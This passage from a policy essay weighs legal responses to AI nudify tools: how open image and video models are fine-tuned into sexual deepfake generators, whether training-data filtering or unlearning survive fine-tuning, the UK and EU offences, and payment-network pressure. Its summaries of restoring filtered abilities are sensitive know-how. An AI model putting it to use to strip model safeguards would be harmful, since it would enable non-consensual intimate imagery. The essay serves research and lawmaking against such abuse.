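A commercial detector also estimated which model had made each item. It attributed the largest share of the fully generated images, 42.4 per cent, to the Stable Diffusion family and another 15.3 per cent to Flux. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Alibaba's Wan family and 7.3 per cent to Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers excluded altered photographs from this analysis because detectors often mistake them for real ones. This is an important gap because nudify tools typically produce altered photographs.

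The 4chan data also support the point about recall. Nearly all the sexual models that people linked to on the board came from one archive site, where 63 per cent of the models were still available after their original host had deleted them at least once.

### What the developers did before release

Kamachee and colleagues chose ten popular families of open video models and compared each family's share of ordinary material on Reddit and Civitai with its share of sexual material. On Reddit, Wan accounted for 16 per cent of the ordinary search results and 40 per cent of the sexual ones. It was the only family whose share of sexual material exceeded its share of ordinary material on all three measures, though the difference was slight on one. They also name Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as overrepresented in sexual material, but each stood out on only one measure. The counts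 cover all sexual material, including videos that depict no real person.

Kamachee and colleagues then read what the ten developers had published about preventing abuse and found very little. No developer described testing whether fine-tuning could enable the model to generate sexual content, or trying to remove that ability after training. Five mentioned non-consensual intimate images in their licences, which are practically unenforceable once people have the weights. Alibaba described its filtering of Wan's training data in one sentence. When the researchers wrote to all ten developers, only CogVideoX's replied, briefly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Alibaba filtered poorly or users trained the ability back in.

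Stability AI's releases allow a closer comparison, because the company changed its training data between versions. It trained version 1 on largely unfiltered web images, removed adult content for version 2, and appears to have included it again for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai. The figures for "other variants" below are calculated from their counts and ratios.

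| Version | Released | Adult content in training data | Sexual variants | Other variants | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | Included | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Filtered | 186 | about 930 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 69 |

Sexual variants fell by 99.5 per cent from version 1 to version 2, but other variants also fell by about 99 per cent, because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. The ratio in the last column is therefore a fairer measure of filtering's effect, and it fell by a little more than half. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may explain part of the drop.

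No one seriously tried to undo the filter in Stable Diffusion 2. Anyone who wanted sexual images could stay with version 1, and many did. Users complained that the new version was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and Stability AI seems to have reversed course in response. This is a good argument for a legal duty rather than a voluntary one, since a company that filters when its competitors don't can lose users to them.

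### Removing harmful material from the training data

Supporters' main proposed remedy is to filter the training data. The developer runs software that scores each picture or document for unwanted content, discards whatever scores too high, and trains the model on the rest. Users who want the missing ability have to train it back in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering an intuitive countermeasure, because models acquire most of their core knowledge during the first, largest stage of training.

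Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on images of children and adult nudity can generate sexual images of children even if its training data contained no images of abuse. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

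Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents a model from generating such material. They trained image models from scratch on two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, with and without the pictures that software had flagged as showing children. Generating the abuse material itself would have been illegal, so they tested the models on pictures of a child wearing glasses and asked people to judge the results. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 per cent of the children. At that rate, filtering the datasets of billions of pictures that companies use would miss millions of pictures of children.

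Difficulty here means the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which means more than one attempt in five succeeded. After a short round of fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered models.

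A better detector would not solve the problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing an early version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character, but after brief fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering out children offers "no protection to open-weight models". Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and filtered models drew older-looking mothers.

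Filtering has worked better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list and, in some versions, used a second program to review them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training, and did not reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

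O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much this resistance helps, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the bigger obstacle to be finding good training material, and note that the research dataset and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make. That is hardly an obstacle for nudity, because suitable pictures are plentiful online. This probably explains much of the gap between the two results, although the experiments also used different types of model and different measures of success.

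Research from 2026 is mixed on whether safeguards in open models can last. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models to actively suppress medical knowledge instead of only leaving it out of the training data. Restoring that knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse only at viral proteins, but calls robust safeguards for open weights an unsolved problem.

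*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation for O'Brien and colleagues' result. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour, and some respond to fine-tuning more slowly than others. The paper reports that rearranging the unfiltered model's weights into a slower set took little compute and made the model about as resistant as the filtered one. The missing knowledge may therefore have had little to do with how slowly the filtered model relearned.

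Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call *unlearning*. Most of these methods are easy to undo. Kamachee and colleagues cite an encouraging exception, a method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual pictures, though that is still well short of permanent removal.

Even a barrier that is hard to get past has a weakness in this market, because only one person needs to get past it. Filtering may stop a teenager who downloads a base model and types a request, but small developers know how to fine-tune, and they share or sell the result to everybody else. A filter that added a week to their work would delay the first nudify add-on for a new model by a week, but it would not slow the people who use the add-on after that.

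### What a duty could require

No developer can currently promise an open image model that resists fine-tuning, so a law requiring one would effectively ban open release. A duty to test and disclose is more realistic. A developer would have to publish how it filtered the training data, test the model before and after fine-tuning, and perhaps offer it on its own servers for a time before releasing the weights. With that information, outsiders could at least have judged how Alibaba filtered Wan's training data.

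Arkansas has chosen liability through Act 827, passed in April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" against it. The experiments make that phrase hard to apply to open weights. A court might accept filtering as the best anyone can do, or it might decide that a safeguard users can remove in minutes is not reasonable.

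### Models already in circulation

Critics reply that new duties come too late, because the models that people already use for abuse will remain available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer that obstacles can reduce harm without preventing it. They cite research on online piracy, in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They also note that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little skill, and that the first widely available models shape what later developers build and what users expect.

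The piracy research is about search engines, so it supports action against finished services more directly than it supports duties on publishers. Old models also stay in use. SDXL, released in July 2023, still accounted for 36 per cent of the generated celebrity images on 4chan in early 2026, so new duties would probably do little about still pictures for years. They could do more where the technology is still improving and people want the newest model, as with video. Kamachee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that decisions in the coming months could set the pattern for video, but Wan's share of the videos on 4chan soon afterwards suggests that part of that opportunity has passed.

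Some tools were built without a large company's model. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces many nudify programs to face-swapping models that independent programmers have published since 2017. One of these, DeepFaceLab, used a dataset about 28,000 times smaller than Stable Diffusion's. The results often look fake, but they still humiliate the person shown. Rules written for corporate image generators would miss such models, whose developers built them for abuse and have no interest in safeguards.

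Ding and Suresh also find that filtering is harder for images of adults. Law enforcement databases can help a developer find known images of child abuse, all of which are illegal. No comparable database exists for adults, and a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. A cautious developer would therefore have to remove nearly all nudity, which would also affect artists and people who choose to make sexual images of themselves. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual and nonconsensual sexual images, and that the law in some places is likely to protect the consensual ones.

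### Chinese developers and the value of open release

Wan and Hunyuan account for nearly three-quarters of the videos on 4chan, and both come from Chinese companies that Western regulators would struggle to punish. If only Western developers had to filter, users could switch to Chinese models, and the rule would shift business without reducing abuse. The objection is weaker for still images, because about 58 per cent of the generated images come from the models of Stability AI, which is British, and Black Forest Labs, which is German.

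Supporters can also answer that a government may set conditions for selling or offering a model in its own market, wherever the developer is based. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already work this way. A company with customers in Europe, such as Alibaba, therefore has some reason to comply. A developer that only posts the weights online and sells nothing there has much less reason, so a regulator would have to turn to the hosts that distribute the files.

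The remaining objection is that duties could discourage open release altogether. A publisher who might have to answer for what strangers do with its weights can avoid that risk by keeping them private. Open weights let researchers examine a model directly and let small companies build products without depending on a few large suppliers. They also help safety research. Creţu and colleagues used an open model for their test of perfect filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study them.

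Kamachee and colleagues agree that open models have these benefits, and they argue for safeguards because they don't want to prohibit release. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of less than 1 per cent suggests that filtering can take little computing, but that figure is for text. Creţu and colleagues found that the best methods for detecting children in pictures need a great deal of computing. Releasing a model in stages is also a greater burden for a university group or a start-up than for Alibaba, as Kamachee and colleagues concede. A legislature could make the duty less of a deterrent to release by applying it only to generators of realistic images and video, and by protecting developers who carry out a published list of tests from liability for what others do later. Most open-model developers would then have little to do, but a skilled small developer could still fine-tune the released models.

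## The case for making it a crime to build or supply the tool

Safeguards in a base model do little to stop a skilled developer from removing them and selling the result. Supporters of a criminal ban want to punish that developer directly. They argue that the law should treat a tool for abusing people like other articles made for use in crime, and that police should be able to act against whoever builds or sells it without waiting for a victim to come forward.

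English law already treats some other tools this way. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article knowing that somebody designed it for fraud, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains a similar offence for hacking tools. The UK's new ban on nudify tools is part of a much larger law, and the government's overview of that law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, also lists bans on electronic devices for stealing vehicles and on "SIM farms" with no legitimate purpose. (A SIM farm holds many phone SIM cards at once, and fraudsters use it to send scam messages in bulk.)

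The comparison is most persuasive if nudify tools have no good use, and they have almost none. Adults could use one on pictures of themselves, or of a partner who has agreed. But the services on sale make no serious effort to prevent other uses, though many have users tick a box about consent. Lawmakers have therefore allowed for consent in their bans and made the supplier responsible for checking it.

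Supporters also say the maker is a better target for prosecution than thousands of users. Cases against users are slow and often fail. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, missing platform data and national borders can hinder British prosecutions over images made with Grok. In October 2026 three organisations submitted a formal complaint about police failings in image-abuse cases, which included testimony from more than 100 survivors (#NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*).

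Even a successful case against a user leaves the tool available. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that a South Australian court sentenced a man to two years and three months for making and sharing deepfake pornography of a teenage girl, but spared him immediate prison. That case dealt with one offender, whereas a single nudify site can have hundreds of thousands of visitors a month. Many users are schoolchildren, whom few people want to imprison. Viscount Colville, a member of the House of Lords, argued in December 2025 that nudify apps were so common in schools that they were effectively normal (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

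This argument depends on police being able to find the makers, who may be as anonymous as their customers. It is still a good reason to have the offence, so that the makers they do find can be prosecuted.

### Section 99 of the UK Act

British law first dealt with people who make or share intimate deepfakes. A 2023 Act covered sharing them without consent, and a 2025 Act covered creating one of an adult or asking someone else to, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Regulators had few powers against the tools themselves. The week Colville spoke, the communications regulator Ofcom fined a nudify app, but only for failing to check its users' ages. The government then added a new offence to its crime bill in the Lords, according to the House of Commons Library.

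Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I. The offence covers any "generator of purported intimate images", meaning a thing for creating fake intimate images of a person or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" can be a program, a computer file or an online service. A person commits the offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator. This applies even if nobody pays for the generator, and prosecutors do not need to show that anyone used it to make an image.

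Prosecutors also do not have to prove what the developer intended. They need to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think he made or supplied the thing for use as a generator. Calling a website an "art tool" therefore does little to protect a developer whose advertisements show clothed women next to fake nudes of them. The Fraud Act, by contrast, requires proof of what the supplier knew or intended.

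The main defence is that the defendant took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on anyone who had not consented. The defendant has to prove this, normally on the balance of probabilities. Consent is not part of the definition of the offence, so a business that makes fake nudes only of willing customers must still be ready to prove that it took those steps. Other defences protect Ofcom, the security services and anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime.

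The offence carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months also has to register with the police as a sex offender. The offence covers acts anywhere in the world by British nationals and by companies and associations formed under UK law. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. The same rule covers partnerships and informal associations, so two friends who run a bot together can be liable even if they never register a company.

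Hosts have separate protection. A company that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know that the file was a generator and removes it promptly once it does know. The protection covers any service available over the internet, including model hosts and probably app stores. Section 99 sets no deadline for "promptly" and does not require hosts to search for such files. Platforms have 48 hours under another part of the Act to remove an intimate image after somebody reports it.

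### The seller of a nudify bot

Suppose a man in Leeds runs a nudify bot on Telegram, using a model he bought from a stranger, and charges a pound a picture. Section 99 covers him even though he didn't train the model, because he supplies a service whose name and price list make its purpose obvious. The stranger who adapted the model commits the offence separately, as does anyone who resells access.

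The seller's only realistic argument is the defence, and a tick-box would not be enough when stronger checks are easy to think of. For example, he could accept only photographs that match a live picture of the customer. A service that did this reliably might have a defence, but it would lose most of the customers who now pay for such bots.

Liability is harder to determine when the seller lives abroad. A British national who moves to Spain remains liable, but the rule on acts abroad does not apply to a Spaniard who has never left Spain. Prosecutors would have to argue that he supplies the bot in England whenever an English customer uses it, and section 99 does not settle whether that argument works. The answer may determine whether the offence covers much of the market, since the network Bellingcat traced operated across several countries.

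### The uploader of a celebrity add-on

A student might train a LoRA on 20 photographs of an actress and upload it to a model host. Depending on the base model and the request, the LoRA can help produce a fake nude of her or an ordinary picture of her at a bus stop.

The word "facilitating" seems broad enough to cover one part of a working tool, so the result would depend on how a reasonable person saw the circumstances. A jury could easily convict if the student posted sexual sample images or recommended a pornographic base model to go with the add-on, but conviction looks unlikely if he posted only portraits. Most uploads would look more like the second case, because uploaders already avoid explicit tags and the new offence gives them another reason to.

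If a court did decide that the add-on was a generator, the defence would be hard to apply. The student cannot control a file after strangers have downloaded it. He could forbid sexual use in the description, but that would stop nobody. With no guidance in section 99, a court might accept that he took every step open to him or decide that the reasonable step was not to upload the file.

Another difficulty is that the work can be split between people who have no contact with each other. One person may upload an add-on for a face and another an add-on for nude bodies, and each can plausibly say that the other's file is the abusive part. It is also unclear whether a person who posted an add-on in 2024 and has left it online since June 2026 is "offering to supply" it today.

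The host faces less legal risk than either uploader. It has no duty to remove an add-on until it knows the file is a generator, and if the file is ambiguous, it can reasonably say it did not know. A general complaint that the site is full of such models would probably not count as knowledge of any particular one.

### The publisher of a general image editor

A small company publishes an app that replaces any part of a photograph with whatever the user describes. Most customers remove strangers from holiday pictures, but some use it to undress people in photos. A reasonable person would probably not say that the company supplies the app "for use as" a generator, because the offence depends on the app's purpose, not everything it can do. Kingsley Napley similarly describes the offence as aimed at software designed to strip clothes from images of real people.

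That answer can change if the company advertises on pornographic sites, or discovers that most of its income comes from fake nudes and leaves the app as it is. The boundary matters in practice because ISD counted some poorly safeguarded picture editors as nudify sites. A company near that boundary can protect itself by blocking requests for nudity, checking the finished pictures and closing the accounts of people who evade the blocks. It can take all these steps because it runs the app on its own servers.

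They are not available to a company that releases the editor's weights. That company can filter the training data, test the model and publish the results, but Creţu and colleagues' experiments suggest that users could restore a missing ability with a little fine-tuning. For open-model developers, probably the most important unresolved question about the offence is whether "all reasonable steps" could ever include keeping the weights private.

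### Models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a separate and stricter offence for models optimised to produce sexual images of children. In the UK it was already a crime to make, possess or share such images, including AI-generated ones, but the models were legal. The government's child-abuse factsheet for the Act says that offenders fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that generated images of 128 named victims. The charity also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

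Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales. The offence differs from the adult version in several ways.

| | Adult images (section 99) | Child abuse images (section 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Not an offence | Offence |
| Main defence | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | For possession or supply, did not know or have cause to suspect what the thing was |
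| Maximum prison sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not yet in force in late August 2026 |

The ban on possession is the biggest difference in practice. A person who downloads a nudify model and keeps it at home does not break section 99, although using it on someone without consent is a crime under the 2025 Act. Under section 72, police who find an optimised model on a suspect's computer would not need to prove that he had used it or passed it on, so the law could reach people who generate material on their own computers. However, the official text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed section 72 as "prospective" in August, which means ministers had not yet brought it into force.

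The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. Section 72 does not say this explicitly, but it applies only to tools made or adapted for creating these images, which would exclude an ordinary base model. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold models covered by the offence for testing.

### The European Union's ban

The EU has instead added nudification to the practices its AI Act prohibits. The Commission had not proposed this. Spain suggested a ban during negotiations over a law to simplify the AI Act, and Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package, according to comments the Council of the EU (2026) collected. The Council and Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The simplifying law entered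 into force on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits selling, launching or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, pictures of people who do not exist, or edits to an existing nude that expose nothing more.

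A supplier breaks the rule if making such material is the system's "intended purpose". A supplier also breaks it by lacking reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and responding to reports of abuse. According to the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the supplier released the system, for example as open source.

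The nudify bot fails the first test. The general image editor falls under the second, so the EU rule covers it more clearly than section 99 does and gives its publisher clearer guidance. A filter that users can turn off in the settings, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022, would probably not count as adequate. It is less clear whether a short fine-tuning job counts as a "significant" technical change. If it does, a publisher would not be responsible when users fine-tune the model to produce nudity again.

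The ban may not cover the celebrity add-on. It applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, so a LoRA file with no interface may not qualify. Supply to the EU market must also take place in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobbyist who shares a file for free could argue that his sharing does not meet that test.

The AI Act binds suppliers wherever they are based if they offer their systems in the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It therefore covers an American selling a bot to customers in France as well as a Spaniard doing the same. But the rule on suppliers concerns the EU market, and EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the law still does not address exports of systems that the EU prohibits at home. EDRi accepts that the ban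 responds to real harm but says that legislators rushed it through the wrong procedure. Individual customers also mostly fall outside the ban because the AI Act does not regulate purely personal use, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

Breaking the EU rule is also not automatically a crime. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. That would worry a large company, but under Article 99 of the AI Act a small or medium-sized firm faces whichever limit is lower. A nudify business with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €35,000, unless the country concerned had also made the conduct a crime. The threat of three years in a British prison would probably deter small developers more, if they think they might be caught.

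Bans on the tool itself are less common outside Europe. Ding and colleagues found that few American state laws address the technology at all, and Minnesota's ban on nudify services faces a free-speech challenge. The more usual approach is to prosecute the person who made and shared the images, as in the Australian case above.

### Whether the offence catches too much

Critics of laws like section 99 worry that they will catch general tools, because the offence covers anything that "facilitates" a fake nude, requires no proof of intent, and leaves the defendant to prove that he was careful. A large company can pay lawyers to document its safeguards, but a student with a portrait add-on can't, and may take it down even though a court would have found it lawful. Supporters reply that the tool must be "for use as" a generator of such images, which already excludes most general software, and that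 the defence protects makers who take sensible precautions.

The reply is convincing for companies that run a tool on their own servers, because they can add safeguards and prove that they did. It is less convincing for people who publish files, because the steps that would count in their case either don't work or amount to not publishing. The criticism therefore holds for a fairly narrow group of face add-ons and open-weight image models, but has little force for the commercial services that make up the visible market.

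Safety testing is another weak point. Kamachee and colleagues want developers to check whether fine-tuning can enable a model to generate sexual content, and a realistic check means building the kind of model section 99 describes. A developer who kept the test model on a secure machine and then deleted it should have a defence. But they would have to rely on that defence, whereas the Act lets ministers authorise such testing in advance when it involves child abuse material.

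Some members of the Lords worried instead that the new offences would cover too little. In March 2026, weeks after the Grok scandal, Baroness Kidron said that officials had been unable to confirm that an amendment under debate would cover general generative models (Parallel Parliament (2026)). An amendment in her name, printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, would have required every online service to assess the risk that people could use it to create child abuse images. Services regulated by Ofcom would have had two working days to report any such risk they found. The final Act instead lets ministers bring more chatbots under existing online safety law.

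Kidron's approach suits general tools better than a criminal offence does. A regulator can tell a company to improve a filter and check again a month later, whereas a jury can only decide whether someone is guilty. The criminal offence could then be kept for the people its supporters mainly had in mind, who build or sell a tool because it undresses people. Clearer guidance would also help careful developers who fall between these two groups. The Home Office published guidance for police in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), but it is non-statutory and courts do not have to follow it.

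### Enforcement so far

No charge or conviction under section 66I appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how well the offence works, because the offence covers only conduct since 29 June, police received their guidance three and a half months later, and cases that depend on seized computers often take more than a year. The child-abuse offence cannot produce any cases until ministers bring it into force.

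The EU ban is even newer. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten largest nudify sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. A few hours is too short to test any law, but the operators had known about the ban since the summer and evidently did not expect enforcement on the first day.

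The one site that had gone offline operated under Estonian law. This fits the expectation that a ban works first on operators with a legal presence in the EU, but it is weak evidence, because it is a single case and nobody has established why the site closed. Only about a sixth of the ten sites' visits in October came from the EU, so an operator elsewhere could block European visitors and keep most of his traffic.

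National authorities will handle most cases against small developers, because the EU's central AI Office mainly supervises systems whose supplier also built the underlying model. That includes Grok but not a bot running on someone else's model. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to demand information from Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudify apps away from users. Unlike the anonymous operator of a nudify site, these companies are easy to locate and have a lot to lose in Europe.

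## The case for making payment firms, app stores and hosts cut off suppliers

A small developer may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money to pay a judgment. An analysis for the California Legislature cited these problems as a reason to extend liability to the firms that serve such developers. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and 18 months later his office was still trying to deliver court papers to one defendant, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

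Regulators can reach firms such as Visa, Apple and Cloudflare much more easily than they can reach lone developers and small teams. One of these firms may serve hundreds of developers, and it can close an account abroad without waiting for a foreign court. Intermediaries also hold useful records. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that San Francisco traced some operators partly by contacting the search and payment companies involved.

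Supporters of this approach must also show that a developer would struggle to replace a firm that drops him. The difficulty varies greatly by type of intermediary, and the best early evidence on it comes from research on email spam.

### Why banks mattered more than web hosts

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which supplier's loss would hurt spam sellers most. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the websites, and picked out those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most belonged to *affiliate programs*, businesses that run the shop and take the payments while independent advertisers send the spam for a commission.

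The researchers then placed more than 100 orders. Card records for 76 of them identified the bank that received the money, and these payments went to only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam. This figure assumes that every site in an affiliate program used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

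Other suppliers were concentrated too. One company had registered almost 40 per cent of the web addresses. But Levchenko and colleagues measured the damage to a seller as the cost of replacing what he had lost plus the sales he missed in the meantime. Losing an address did little damage by that measure, because a new one could cost less than a dollar. A new *merchant account*, which lets a business accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no provider willing to open one in under five days.

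A seller whose bank dropped him could also lose money he had already earned. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 per cent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A shop with card sales of $10,000 a day would have up to $180,000 held back, and would lose another $140,000 in sales if it took two weeks to find a new bank. For a nudify developer who takes $200 a day, those figures would be $3,600 and $2,800.

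These results are a reason not to read too much into a supplier's market share. For example, Cloudflare delivers pages for more than half of the nudify sites that ISD surveyed, but that does not show how long a site would stay offline if Cloudflare dropped it.

### What happened after a complaint

Visa and Mastercard already had a way to act against illegal sales. As Krebs on Security (2012) explained, their contracts bar merchants from selling anything illegal in the buyer's country. When somebody complains, the card network warns the merchant's bank about the complaint and possible fines. The bank investigates and may contest the complaint. If it does not contest it, it must prevent further sales or pay fines that increase each time.

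In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested how well such complaints worked. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software, and completed 429. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The researchers then looked at the next purchase from each program after one of its accounts went out of use. The table compares accounts that had received a complaint with accounts that closed for other reasons.

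| Next purchase from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |
| No further purchase succeeded, software only | 18% (8 of 44) | 38% (6 of 16) |
| No further purchase succeeded, medicines only | 18% (26 of 141) | 13% (4 of 32) |

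Complaints usually forced a program to change banks, which could cost it more than $1 million in withheld revenue, but they did not usually stop it from selling. The share of programs with no further successful purchase was only slightly higher after a complaint. The figure for software was much higher, but it is based on six accounts. Some purchases may also have failed because sellers recognised the researchers and refused their orders.

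There is other evidence for the difference between software and medicines. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every program that sold pirated software, and went after each new account as it appeared. This was apparently Microsoft, since Savage (2013) dates its complaints to that month. Banks could expect trouble from any such customer, and most of the trade collapsed. Two programs kept their banks by removing the company's products and continuing to sell other firms' software, since only a brand's owner could complain about it, though one participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed.

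Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, the complaints against them were less systematic, and they adapted. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, although one advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders then went through. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Nearly half of pharmacy transactions in the study's last eight months carried a false category. According to McCoy (2016), illicit payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers by 2016.

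Payment pressure can therefore work against nudify services if somebody applies it to the whole market and keeps going, but it is less clear who would do that. Microsoft had a commercial reason to buy from each pirate and complain, whereas a woman in a fake nude seldom knows which site made it. A public agency could make the test purchases using a picture of an invented person, as reporters have done. The new bans on nudify tools should also help, because a card network can more easily act against a sale that is plainly illegal in the customer's country, even when no prosecutor can reach the seller.

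The comparison has limits because the spam data are about 15 years old, and a small seller today can often accept cards through a large payment company without approaching a bank. McCoy and colleagues found that sellers who turned to PayPal or Bitcoin after losing card payments had little success, but cryptocurrency was unfamiliar to most customers at the time.

### Company rules and letters from officials

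Intermediaries can act under their own rules. The payment company Stripe, for example, forbids its customers from selling pornography. But 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found in September 2023 that Stripe was taking payments for two AI image sites, Civitai and Mage.Space, where users had made sexual images of real people. Mage.Space users paid $4 or $15 a month to generate sexual images. The site prohibited nonconsensual ones, but reporters found them by searching it for a celebrity's name and a sex act. Stripe did not answer the reporters' questions. Civitai's card processor dropped the site in 2025.

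Officials can press firms to apply such rules more strictly. On 22 August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, asking them to describe how they find and cut off sellers of nonconsensual deepfakes and of the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). The attorneys general noted that such sellers displayed the companies' logos on their websites, and cited Mastercard's 2020 decision to stop serving Pornhub as a precedent.

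The attorneys general wanted the companies to search for these sellers instead of waiting for reports. Mastercard's reply, which Payments Dive published, was more limited. A spokesperson said the company investigates specific instances of illegal activity when it sees or learns of them. The other five companies did not immediately comment.

Officials can send a letter quickly and without a new law, so they can use the same method against other products. Payments Dive reported that 25 attorneys general sent similar letters to nine payment companies in April 2026 about illegal sales of e-cigarettes and tobacco. But ignoring a letter breaks no law, and the public may never learn what a company changed in response.

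### Assembly Bill 621

California has gone further and made some intermediaries liable. *Assembly Bill No. 621* (AB 621, 2025) lets public prosecutors and the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" its unlawful creation and disclosure.

It is hard to prove knowledge against a firm with millions of customers, so the law provides an easier way to do it. This applies to firms that enable the continuing operation of a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a site, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create deepfake pornography.

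1. A person shown in an image, or a public prosecutor, sends the firm evidence that it is enabling a service that breaks the law. The notice has to name the service, describe what the firm does for it, and give the sender's contact details.
2. The firm has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop. A court can extend the period to protect a police investigation.
3. If the firm has not stopped by then, a court will presume that it knowingly or recklessly helped.

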